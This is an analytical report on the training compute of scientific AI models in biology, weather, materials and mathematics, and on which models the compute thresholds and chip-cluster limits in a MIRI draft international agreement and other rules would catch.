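Epoch AI estimates that the top protein language models use about ten times more training compute than the top specialised models, its term for biology models that predict specific properties such as structure. ESM3 has about a thousand times more parameters than AlphaFold 2, but AlphaFold 2 reuses its parameters so heavily that this difference explains almost none of the gap.

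AlphaFold 2's main training lasted about a week. At 40% utilisation, its chips performed about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in that time and processed 2.6 billion amino acids:

1.9 × 10^21 / 2.6 × 10^9 ≈ 7 × 10^11 FLOP per amino acid

ESM3's cost per token follows from its number of parameters:

6 × (98.5 × 10^9) ≈ 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token

AlphaFold 2 and ESM3 used about the same compute per unit of data. ESM3's total is hundreds of times higher because it processed 1.8 trillion tokens, roughly 700 times as much data as AlphaFold 2. A different assumption about AlphaFold 2's utilisation would change its estimated compute per amino acid by at most a factor of two.

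Protein sequences are plentiful because DNA is cheap to sequence and software can translate genes into protein sequences. Epoch AI counted more than 7 billion of them in the main public databases in early 2024, and a language model can train on all of them without labels. A structure predictor needs known structures to train on, and determining a protein's structure in the laboratory is slow. The Protein Data Bank, the world's main archive of experimental structures, held about 213,000.

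Training for longer on the same structures eventually stops helping. While developing AlphaFold 3, Abramson and colleagues saw some of the model's abilities peak early and then decline, most likely because it was overfitting, or memorising its limited examples instead of learning rules that apply to new ones. They responded by changing how often each kind of example appeared in training and by choosing a version of the model from before the decline.

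Developers can ease the shortage of structures by training models partly on predicted ones, as they did for AlphaFold 2 and 3. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which can be used to train new models. Predicted structures can't fully replace experiments, however, because they contain the errors of the model that made them.

The gap between Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3 in the table is 50- to 200-fold, much wider than tenfold. Epoch AI compared the four largest models of each type over several years, so a single record-breaking run affects its figure less. Its accounting can also narrow the gap because, according to its *Biology AI Models Documentation*, a model's total includes the compute used to train any existing model it contains. The total for a structure predictor built on a protein language model therefore includes the language model's compute.

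### The main releases of 2025 and 2026

ESMFold2, which Biohub released in 2026, predicts the structures of proteins and the complexes they form, as AlphaFold 3 does. It is built on ESMC-6B, whose parameters stay fixed while the structure predictor trains. Latent Space's *ESM*, an interview with Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, contrasts this approach with AlphaFold's dependence on related sequences. Those are hard to find for antibodies, which mutate very quickly. ESMC has already learned patterns from billions of proteins, so ESMFold2 has less need to look up relatives of each new one.

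Under Epoch AI's rule, ESMFold2's training compute is at least the 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP used to train its base model, which makes it one of the largest specialised models. Counting only the structure predictor's training would probably give a far lower figure. As more developers build on existing models, it will become harder to distinguish structure predictors that need little compute from language models that need a lot.

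Profluent's ProGen3, a protein language model for generating new proteins, has 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Training would have used 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP if every parameter were active on each token. Only some are, so the true total is lower, though probably still around 10^23 FLOP.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome took much less compute to train. It takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how cells will use them, such as which genes will be active and how the cell will edit the resulting RNA. Google DeepMind said that training a single version took four hours. Even 10,000 TPU v3 cores, the type used to train AlphaFold 2, would perform less than 10^22 FLOP in that time at top speed. The released model learned from several such versions, so its total training compute was higher than that of a single version.

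Boltz-2 predicts structures and how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein, which is important in drug discovery. Training took around a week on 64 A100s, or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% utilisation. This is in the same range as the training compute of AlphaFold 2, which first won its field's main competition five years earlier.

Single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Researchers can use one to simulate switching off a gene. *AI for Biologists* gives the example of Geneformer, which suggested treatment targets for a heart muscle disease that later experiments supported. Developers of these models rarely publish compute totals. The largest totals belong to models that started out as something else. C2S-Scale, which Google and Yale University released in 2025, is a version of the general language model Gemma 2 with further training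 on cell data. Gemma 2 has 27 billion parameters and trained on 13 trillion tokens:

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

With its base model included, C2S-Scale is nearly level with Evo 2, but almost none of that compute went into biology.

Newer models do not always use more compute. In 2026, an AI research agent at Tencent trained HyPLM-Flash with slightly less compute than AlphaFold 2. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between HyPLM-Flash and ESMC-6B in predicting the effects of mutations, although ESMC-6B used 83 times as much training compute.

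### Where the estimates disagree

Most of the smaller reported totals are close to the formula's results. Biohub reports 2.17 × 10^22 FLOP for the 600-million-parameter ESMC, and the formula gives 2.1 × 10^22. For AMPLIFY-350M, another protein language model, the developers report 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The formula gives 5.3 × 10^21, which is higher partly because the token count includes empty padding.

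ESM-2 650M is an exception. Lin and colleagues get 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP from the formula, but its developers estimated 1.6 × 10^22 from the number of days their chips ran. This fourfold difference is twice the largest in the earlier comparisons that Erben and colleagues cite. An estimate from chip time includes interruptions and repeated work unless they are subtracted, and it depends on the utilisation the developers assumed. The same uncertainty affects ESM2-15B, which the formula puts just below 10^23 FLOP and a hardware estimate could easily put above.

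For xTrimoPGLM-100B, the choice of method matters more. Epoch AI's total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP matches the formula, but Epoch AI also reports that the developers used 768 A100s from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At top speed, the chips could have performed 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in those 163 days, so the formula implies a utilisation of only 18%. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical of large runs, which would give between 1.0 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Most likely, the chips were idle for part of the period or repeated work after failures. The formula is probably closer to the compute that contributed to the final model, but someone with only the hardware records might have concluded that xTrimoPGLM used more compute than ESM3.

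Published estimates for the same model can differ. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) lists ProtBERT, an older protein language model, at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, while Epoch AI included it among models of 10^22 FLOP or more. When a developer publishes no total, researchers can estimate one. *ProtModernBERT* does this by formula for the 150-million-parameter ESM-2, giving 9 × 10^20 FLOP. As a check, the researchers took the known compute of a similar model, adjusted it for differences in compute per training step and number of steps, and got 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP.

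When Epoch AI has two usable estimates, it can take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For DNABERT, an early DNA model, the hardware method gave 1.4 × 10^20 and the formula gave 8.1 × 10^19, so the database records about 1.1 × 10^20. This is a sensible compromise when neither method is clearly better, but readers who look only at the final number can miss a disagreement between the estimates.

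### Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models

Epoch AI has collected data on biology models in three rounds. The first, in early 2024, covered nearly a hundred models trained on biological sequences and aimed to find those near the threshold of 10^23 operations in President Biden's executive order. Only xTrimoPGLM exceeded it, though more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov announced an expansion to over 360 models, prioritizing recent ones notable for their capability, scale or scientific impact.

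The third round, published in 2026 and commissioned by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, is much broader. Epoch AI searched two large databases of academic papers and a chemistry preprint server for models released since about September 2024. The search covered nine categories, including protein engineering, drug-like molecules, genome editing, vaccines and the properties of pathogens, and returned about 34,000 papers. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, keeping uncertain cases, and then screened the full texts. Another language model extracted details such as each model's size and training data. The resulting database contains 1,196 models.

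People fully checked 72 of these entries, chosen because the model was highly cited, came from a prominent developer or was published in a leading journal. Software alone filled in most of the details for the other 1,124, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The survey is more reliable for describing the whole field than for looking up any one model.

Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Epoch AI has estimated training compute for only a small subset, with estimates from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. An A100 at 40% utilisation would perform 10^17 FLOP in about 13 minutes, although Epoch AI compares the bottom of the range to one chip running for a day. Many university groups could train models at this end of the range on a desktop computer.

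About one in five of the models (253) are fine-tuned versions of existing ones. ESM-2 is the most common starting point, with 58 models built on it. A typical laboratory relies on a large training run that another organisation has already paid for.

Epoch AI also found that the largest biology runs used two orders of magnitude less compute than those at the frontier of AI. The language model Grok 4 has the largest run in Epoch AI's wider records, which it estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 220 times Evo 2's total. Newer language models may have used more. Many capable language models are much closer to the largest biology models, however. DeepSeek V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one and a half times as much as Evo 2.

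### What the data miss

The 2025 dataset had compute estimates for 163 of its 361 models, including 66 protein or DNA language models. The documentation for June 2025 gives slightly different numbers, 147 of 368, but by either count more than half of the models had no estimate, mostly because scientists don't publish the necessary details. The dataset had the number of chips for 40% of models and the training time for 22%. It had no utilisation figures, so every hardware estimate in it relies on an assumed figure.

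Probably few large published models lack compute estimates, since expensive training runs attract attention. The 2026 survey also has some gaps because it was based on papers. Epoch AI left out 165 papers that it would have had to buy individually, and if a company announced a model without a paper, the database would include it only if someone at Epoch AI already knew of it.

Unannounced company models are a more serious gap. Universities produce most of the published models, but companies are much more prominent among the notable ones and trained several of the largest models in the table. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little insight into what biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies develop in-house. Drug companies also hold large private collections of experimental results, which they could use to train models that nobody else could.

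As far as is publicly known, Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, has not disclosed the training compute of its later in-house models, and no large pharmaceutical company has published a comparable figure. A private model larger than Evo 2 is technically feasible. A company with 1,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and BioMap and Tsinghua University ran 768 older A100s for more than five months in 2023. Judging by AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, structure predictors for drug discovery would normally need far less compute, so an undisclosed run of this size would most likely be for a language model trained on sequences.

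## How much compute did GraphCast and models of weather, materials and mathematics use?

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, had the largest documented training run of any scientific model outside biology. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) reports about 80,000 chip-days for the main phase, which comes to roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about the same as Evo 2. Most of that compute probably went into searching for proofs, and it is debatable whether search counts as training. Models of weather and materials used much less, mostly between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP. The weather model GraphCast probably used a little under 10^22 FLOP.

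### GraphCast

GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, forecasts global weather up to ten days ahead. It predicts the state of the atmosphere in six hours from the current state and the state six hours ago, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Each state consists of 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at 37 heights, at each of about a million grid points. Google DeepMind trained the model on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

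Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, put the training time at roughly four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. Each chip has a top speed of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and four weeks contain about 2.42 million seconds:

32 × (2.75 × 10^14) × (2.42 × 10^6) ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP at top speed

At 40% utilisation the total is 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the estimates fall on either side of 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft agreement. To exceed 10^22, the chips would have had to average 47% of their top speed for the whole four weeks. That seems unlikely for a graph network, which spends much of its time fetching numbers from scattered places in memory. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, measured 18% to 36% on graph networks for materials, even after rewriting much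 of the software for speed. At those rates GraphCast would have used 4 to 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

### The other models

*Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) compares the training compute of several weather models, including the paper's own, Astra. *ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a direct measurement of computing speed for the largest climate model. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for counting the operations of Meta's materials models. The hardware estimates in the table assume 40% utilisation, which is probably too high for several of these models.

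| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Method and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Google DeepMind, 2025 | 3 billion | 300 billion tokens, then its own proof attempts | About 2.5 × 10^24, with search | Hardware, Hubert and colleagues |
| FourCastNet 3 | NVIDIA, 2025 | – | ERA5 | 2 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 | Hardware at 7% to 40%, Choi and Hong |
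| Pangu-Weather | Huawei, 2022 | 256 million in four networks | ERA5 | About 5 × 10^22 | Hardware, rough |
| UMA-L | Meta, 2025 | 700 million | 459 million simulated structures | 2 to 3 × 10^22 | Operation count, Wood and colleagues |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind, 2022 | 36.7 million | ERA5, 39 years | 8.5 × 10^21 | Hardware, Lam and colleagues |
| Aurora | Microsoft, 2024 | 1.3 billion | Weather and climate data | About 6 × 10^21 | Hardware, rough |
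| GenCast | Google DeepMind, 2023 | – | ERA5 | About 5 × 10^21 | Hardware, Choi and Hong |
| ORBIT | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2024 | 113 billion | 1.2 million simulated snapshots | 4.9 × 10^21 | Measured speed, Wang and colleagues |
| AIFS | ECMWF, 2024 | – | ERA5 and later records | About 5 × 10^21 | Hardware, rough |
| eqV2 | Meta, 2024 | 86 million | 113 million simulated structures | 4 × 10^21 | Hardware, Zhou and colleagues |
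| GNoME | Google DeepMind, 2023 | 16.2 million | 89 million simulated structures | Probably well below 10^22 | Chip count, Zhou and colleagues |
| Astra | Seoul National University, 2026 | – | ERA5, 41 years | 6 × 10^20 | Hardware, Choi and Hong |
| CHGNet | University of California, Berkeley, 2023 | 0.41 million | 1.58 million simulated structures | 9 × 10^19 | Hardware, Zhou and colleagues |

### Weather and climate

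GraphCast gives a single forecast. Most newer models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts from the same starting point whose spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is. Astra, one of the leading ensemble models of 2026, needed only 56 hours of training on eight H200 chips:

8 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 201,600 × 0.4 ≈ 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP

Choi and Hong found that Astra beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 98% of 570 combinations of weather variable and forecast length. On average, it was as accurate as GenCast, which took 10.3 times as much compute to train. They measure compute in days on a V100, an older NVIDIA chip, so the conversion to FLOP is approximate. Multiplying Astra's training compute by 10.3 gives 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP for GenCast, while converting GenCast's V100-days directly gives 4.1 × 10^21.

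At the same utilisation, FourCastNet 3 took about 14 times as much compute to train as GraphCast. Its training used 3,413 days of H100 time and 320 days of A100 time, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at top speed and 1.2 × 10^23 at 40% of that speed. But *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes splitting both the model and the data across 1,024 or more chips, which tends to lower utilisation. If the chips ran at 7% of top speed, as ORBIT's did, the total would be only 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

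The three estimates marked "rough" are based on less detailed descriptions of the hardware. Huawei trained each of Pangu-Weather's four networks for about 16 days on 192 V100s. Microsoft pretrained Aurora on 32 A100s for about two and a half weeks, and ECMWF trained AIFS on 64 A100s for about a week. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three.

ORBIT is the clearest example of a model with many parameters and little training compute. It learned from the output of ten conventional climate models, and its developers ran it on 49,152 chips of the Frontier supercomputer. The chips sustained 6.84 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and one pass through the data took 0.8 hours, or 2,880 seconds. Training lasted two and a half passes:

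(6.84 × 10^17) × 2,880 × 2.5 ≈ 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP

ORBIT has nearly three times as many parameters as Evo 2 but used about 1/450 as much compute, because it was trained on only 1.2 million snapshots of the atmosphere. The forecast scores that Wang and colleagues published are for a version with 115 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the full model.

Supercomputer projects often advertise their speed, which can easily be mistaken for total training compute. *AERIS* (2025), a weather model from Argonne National Laboratory with up to 80 billion parameters, sustained 1.02 × 10^19 FLOP/s on the Aurora supercomputer (unrelated to Microsoft's model of the same name). At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes 16 minutes and 10^24 takes about 27 hours. The total depends on how long training runs, and supercomputer time is scarce. *ORBIT-2* (2025), which adds fine detail to coarse climate maps, demonstrates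 training of a 10-billion-parameter model on 32,768 chips, but the chip count alone doesn't determine the total either.

### Materials and physics

Most large materials models predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Chemists can use these predictions to simulate how a battery material conducts ions or how a molecule sticks to a catalyst. The models approximate density functional theory (DFT), a standard but slow way of calculating the behaviour of electrons from the laws of physics.

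Meta's UMA covers molecules, crystals, catalysts and porous materials in a single model. Wood and colleagues calculate that UMA's medium version costs about 270 FLOP per parameter for each atom, against a language model's 6 per token, because an atom exchanges information with up to 30 neighbours during the first stage of training. The large version, UMA-L, processed 2.58 million batches of about 44,000 atoms in that stage, or 1.14 × 10^11 atoms. Using the same factor of 270:

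270 × (7 × 10^8) × (1.14 × 10^11) ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

This fits the developers' planning figure, of the order of 10^22. Pretraining took 25 days and fine-tuning took another six on the same number of chips, so the total for both is probably 2 to 3 × 10^22.

The hardware method gives a much higher estimate. UMA-L's first stage used 128 H100s for 25 days, which would mean 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the operation count is right, utilisation was only about 8%. The medium version, UMA-M, has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them on any one structure. At 40% utilisation, its chip records would imply 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP for all of training, while the operation count for pretraining is 1.2 × 10^21. As with xTrimoPGLM, an estimate based only on chip records would be far too high.

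GNoME, which Google DeepMind used to search for new stable crystals, probably took much less compute to train. Zhou and colleagues list its hardware as four TPU v3 chips, which even at top speed would need almost eight months to perform 10^22 FLOP. Microsoft's MatterSim was trained on about 17 million structures, compared with UMA's 459 million, so it probably also needed less compute than UMA-L.

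Larger materials models are already technically possible. Zhou and colleagues built an 11.5-billion-parameter model called MatRIS-MoE and measured 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP over 1,000 training steps on a Chinese supercomputer. They stopped there because the purpose was to test the machine, and they fully trained only a 1.09-billion-parameter version. By their count, the 1,000 steps covered 30 million of the dataset's 473 million structures, so one complete pass with the large model would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and two or three passes around 10^23.

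For physics more broadly, a recent example is Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from the research group Polymathic AI. It predicts how fluids, plasmas and similar systems change over time. Much of its training data comes from The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations, which would hold about 4 trillion numbers at 32 bits each. Even if Walrus treated every number as a separate token, one pass would take

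6 × (1.3 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

Walrus groups many neighbouring numbers into each token, so a pass through that collection should take far less.

### Why these models are small

Weather archives are large but contain few separate examples. GraphCast's 39 years of data, at one snapshot every six hours, amount to about 57,000 snapshots. Each holds 236 million numbers, so the total is 13 trillion, more than the number of DNA letters Evo 2 was trained on. But the temperature at one grid point is usually close to the temperature 28 kilometres away, and today's weather map resembles yesterday's. Forecasters can't collect more past weather the way biologists can sequence more genomes. They can add simulated climates, as ORBIT's developers did, but a model trained on simulations also learns their errors.

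Materials scientists can always calculate more structures to train on, but the calculations take compute. Meta's team stopped training after two or three passes through its existing data because too many passes led to overfitting. A version of UMA with 5.6 billion parameters, 700 million of them active, was barely better than the ordinary 700-million-parameter model. Wood and colleagues suspect that the size of the dataset limited the improvement.

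The models also stay small because they need to run quickly. Weather services issue new forecasts several times a day, so a model that was slightly more accurate but a hundred times slower would be hard to use. Astra takes 60 steps to make a 15-day forecast, so an ensemble of 50 forecasts takes 3,000 steps. It completes the whole ensemble in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card. GraphCast makes a single ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU.

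The pressure is even stronger in chemistry, where a simulation can require millions of steps. For 1,000 atoms, the small version of UMA runs 16 steps a second and UMA-L runs 1.6, so a million steps would take 17 hours with the small model and a week with the large one. Meta describes UMA-L as a proof of principle and recommends the small version for long simulations.

### The cost of making the data

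Conventional simulations produced most of the training data for these models, and often required a lot of computation. A density functional theory (DFT) calculation can take hours, while a trained model takes less than a second. DFT's running time also grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a molecule with twice as many atoms takes eight times as long.

UMA's 459 million examples all came from such calculations. Open Molecules 2025, one of its five datasets, took billions of processor core-hours to produce. If each core performed 10^10 FLOP/s, every billion core-hours would amount to 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the simulations probably required more compute than training UMA-L.

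None of this computation is AI training. A DFT program solves equations that physicists wrote and adjusts no neural network parameters. The same is true of the climate models that produced ORBIT's data and the weather model that ECMWF combined with old observations to make ERA5. The European Commission's rule on synthetic data might extend to simulations, but only for general-purpose models. Many AI models can also share one dataset, so it would be strange to count all the compute used to produce it toward each model.

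### Mathematics: does search count as training?

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Given an unfinished proof, a network with 3 billion parameters suggests next steps and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the suggestions and follows the promising branches. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and together with a separate geometry system it reached the score of a silver medallist.

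AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. One pass through them takes at most 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP by the standard formula, and even fifty passes would take less than 3 × 10^23. Most of the compute went into the next phase, reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. A language model based on Google's Gemini had translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, Lean checked the results, and the network learned from the successful attempts.

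This phase took about 80,000 days of time on TPU v6e chips, each with a top speed of 9.18 × 10^14 FLOP/s:

80,000 × 86,400 × (9.18 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

At the chips' top speed, the total would be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure could also be much lower than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because generating proof steps one token at a time usually leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. If average utilisation was below 16%, the phase used less than 10^24 FLOP.

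Whether all of this counts as training compute depends on the definition. Searching for a proof doesn't change the network, and AlphaProof performs the same kind of search when someone uses the finished system. The Commission's narrow count includes only parameter updates, so it would exclude most of the search. Its broader count would presumably include the search because it covers synthetic data. The MIRI draft does not settle the question.

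The broader count makes more sense for a compute cap because AlphaProof's attempts were the training data it needed to improve. If a cap excluded them, a developer could use almost unlimited compute for reinforcement learning as long as the updates used little. Even the broader count would exclude the compute used to train Gemini, because Gemini is a parent model.

AlphaProof also does some training while it is being used. For the hardest problems, it generates many variations of the question and trains a copy of its network on them before trying the original again. Hubert and colleagues ran this process for up to hundreds of TPU-days per problem. At 40% utilisation, 300 TPU-days come to about 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than it took to train GraphCast. These runs change the parameters, so they are training even by the narrow definition, although each is meant to answer a single question.

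## Which specialised scientific models would each threshold catch?

No specialised scientific model with known training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, so a cap at that level or higher would stop none of them today. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would rule out new runs on the scale of Evo 2 and ESM3, and probably AlphaProof. The MIRI draft agreement would begin monitoring at 10^22 FLOP. Of the 26 models in the tables for biology, weather, materials and mathematics, 14 are above that threshold and 12 are below it.

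| Threshold (FLOP) | Biology models above it | Other scientific models above it | Largest models below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Evo 2, ESM3, xTrimoPGLM, ProGen3, ESMC-6B, ESMFold2, ESM2-15B, AlphaFold 3, E1-600M, Evo 1 | AlphaProof, FourCastNet 3, Pangu-Weather, UMA-L | GraphCast, 1.2 times below |
| 10^23 | Evo 2, ESM3, xTrimoPGLM, ESMC-6B, ESMFold2, probably ProGen3 | AlphaProof, and FourCastNet 3 on its higher estimate | The smaller Evo 2, 1.1 times below |
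| 10^24 | Evo 2, ESM3 | AlphaProof, if search counts | xTrimoPGLM, 1.7 times below |
| 10^25 | None | None | AlphaProof, 4 times below; Evo 2, 4.4 times |
| 10^26 | None | None | AlphaProof, 40 times below; Evo 2, 44 times |
| 10^27 | None | None | AlphaProof, 400 times below; Evo 2, 440 times |

The table compares only the models' training compute with the thresholds. The EU and California apply their thresholds to general-purpose models, so most of these models would fall outside those laws at any size. The table omits C2S-Scale because nearly all of its compute went into training the language model it is built on.

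Some of these placements are uncertain. ESM3 is 7% above 10^24 FLOP, a margin within the error of most estimates. AlphaProof's placement depends on an assumed utilisation and on whether search counts. GraphCast would cross 10^22 with 18% more compute. Evo 2's placement is more certain because its compute is more than twice the 10^24 threshold and less than a quarter of 10^25. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's training compute at about 150 times AlphaFold's, which can be confusing because that ratio fits the lower estimate for AlphaFold 3, while the ratio to AlphaFold 2 is about 750.

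### Few models, but leading ones

Nearly all scientific models were trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's 2026 biology database, Evo 2 and ESM3 are the only specialised ones known to have used more. Most of the others have no compute estimate, but their size limits how much they could have used. A model with 3 billion parameters, towards the top of the usual range, would have to process about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, six times as many as Evo 2 processed.

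Scientific models are also a small minority of large AI models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Seven or eight of the scientific models in the table are above that level.

A cap at 10^24 would set science back more than the number of models it catches suggests, because those models include Evo 2, ESM3 and AlphaProof, which are among the most ambitious in their fields.

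Size is also a poor measure of usefulness. AlphaFold 2, whose developers won a Nobel Prize, took about 1/300 of the compute that the MIRI draft would allow. The models that other scientists build on are also well below the limit. ESM-2 is the most common starting point in Epoch AI's database, which also has 15 models built on ProtBERT and seven on AlphaFold 2. The largest ESM-2 took about a tenth of the 10^24 FLOP limit. If the cap had been in force since 2020, biologists would still have all three of these models and the smaller Evo 2, but not the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 in its present form.

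### Monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24

Eleven of the 26 models fall in the band where the MIRI draft would require an advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the use of approved techniques only. Under Article IV, the developer's government must send the report, with all the code and data, to the treaty's technical body. Its staff may examine the data under supervision, at the training site or through a secure system, and the body can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access. Either the American or the Chinese inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes, even for a laboratory in France or Japan.

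Supervision continues during training. The developer may make small changes to the procedure only if the body approved them in advance, and must report each one. The body can ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages and at the end. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can pause the run or a whole class of runs.

How much of a burden this would be depends on the science. A drug company with private experimental results or a hospital with patients' genomes would have much more confidential data to protect than a weather laboratory that trains on ERA5, which is a public archive. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a log of who saw the data and protection against copying, and it forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data away. But a company whose main product is the model would still have to hand over a copy of it on request. Article IV also sets no deadline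 for a decision, which could matter to a group with a fixed period of supercomputer time.

The list of approved techniques could be a bigger obstacle than the paperwork. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a system in which monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, but inspectors would flag any developed later. The biology model Evo 2, for example, uses a new network design called StripedHyena 2. NVIDIA, which worked with the Arc Institute on the model, reports that the design trains significantly faster than transformers. A successor to that design would have to be added to the list before anyone could use it above 10^22 FLOP. The technical body might hesitate to add it, because a design that saves compute on DNA might also save compute on text.

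The draft allows the body to update the list. Inspectors are looking for algorithmic progress, and a scientific laboratory is one place where it could happen.

### The exemption in Article IV(4)

The draft lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. For a training run above 10^24 FLOP, an exemption can lift the ban while the body oversees the run. For a run in the monitored band, it can create a presumption of approval, which would remove much of the uncertainty for fields such as weather forecasting.

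The body may grant scientists an exemption but doesn't have to, and either the United States or China can veto it. It is also unclear what counts as medical technology. Evo 2 can help judge mutations linked to breast cancer, but its developers meant it for biology in general. The clause doesn't mention weather, materials or mathematics, so whether models in those fields qualify would depend on the Director-General's judgement. Under Article II, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence.

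Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. But it deals with research topics and does not raise the compute limits in Article IV. A climate laboratory could be allowed to study a method but still need an exemption to train a model with it above 10^24 FLOP.

To get an exemption, a developer would presumably need evidence that its model was safe, and few biology developers collect any. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the models in its database, and 60% of those were leading general language models. Evo 2 is one of the few biology models whose developers assessed its risks before release. Weather and materials developers might get exemptions more easily, since it is harder to see how their models could lead to a catastrophe.

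The ban would apply only to new training. MIRI says people could keep using models from before the agreement, including those above 10^24 FLOP. Biologists could therefore keep using Evo 2, as could whoever holds the largest version of ESM3. But without an exemption, nobody could train a replacement of the same size from scratch, even to add better data.

### The limit on chip clusters

The draft also regulates chips directly. Any connected group of AI chips with more speed or more memory than 16 NVIDIA H100s (15,824 trillion FLOP/s or 1,280 gigabytes) would have to be in a declared facility under continuous inspection. The table applies these limits to the machines used to train several scientific models, assuming each chip has its standard memory.

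| Model | Chips used in training | Speed, in H100s | Memory (GB) | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8 H200s | 8 | 1,128 | No |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4s | 8.9 | 1,024 | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | 64 TPU v3s (128 cores) | 8 | 2,048 | Yes, on memory |
| Boltz-2 | 64 A100s | 20 | At least 2,560 | Yes |
| UMA-L | 128 H100s | 128 | 10,240 | Yes |
| Evo 2 | 2,048 H100s | 2,048 | 163,840 | Yes, 128 times over |

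AlphaFold 2's cluster had half the permitted speed but 1.6 times the permitted memory, because older chips have more memory in proportion to their speed. A team repeating the training today could stay within the limits by using 16 H100s, which would finish in under six days at 40% utilisation. They would take about 16 days to match GraphCast's training compute and 11 years to match Evo 2's.

This follows from how Scher and colleagues designed the limit. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22. Scientists willing to wait could therefore also use unmonitored chips for most runs small enough to escape monitoring.

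Laboratories that use more chips to finish training sooner are more likely to exceed the speed limit. Boltz-2 took only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but its 64 A100s exceed the permitted speed by a quarter. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports that Evo 1 was trained for two weeks on 64 GPUs and another two weeks on 128. Even if all of these were A100s, they would equal 20 and then 40 H100s, so Evo 1 would also exceed the limit. Under the draft, the developers of Boltz-2 could train it without approval, but only in a facility with inspectors.

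The location and ownership of chips in large data centres would change little. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this is too burdensome, since cloud computing customers already work this way. It would be a bigger change for a university department that keeps its machines in its own building.

The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, so inspectors would also visit machines that mostly run conventional simulations. The technical body could slow the connections between chips or restrict the chips' number formats to separate permitted work from banned training. Many simulations need fast connections and high precision, so these measures could interfere with science that involves no AI. But Article VII directs the body to adapt its methods to each site according to how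 likely the chips are to be used for AI, which would help if inspectors applied it generously.

### How far counting rules can move a model

A developer's compute total depends on whether it must include trial runs, failed runs and the compute used to make training data. AlphaFold 2 is a good test case because its developers described an earlier network and a set of synthetic structures that fed into the final model.

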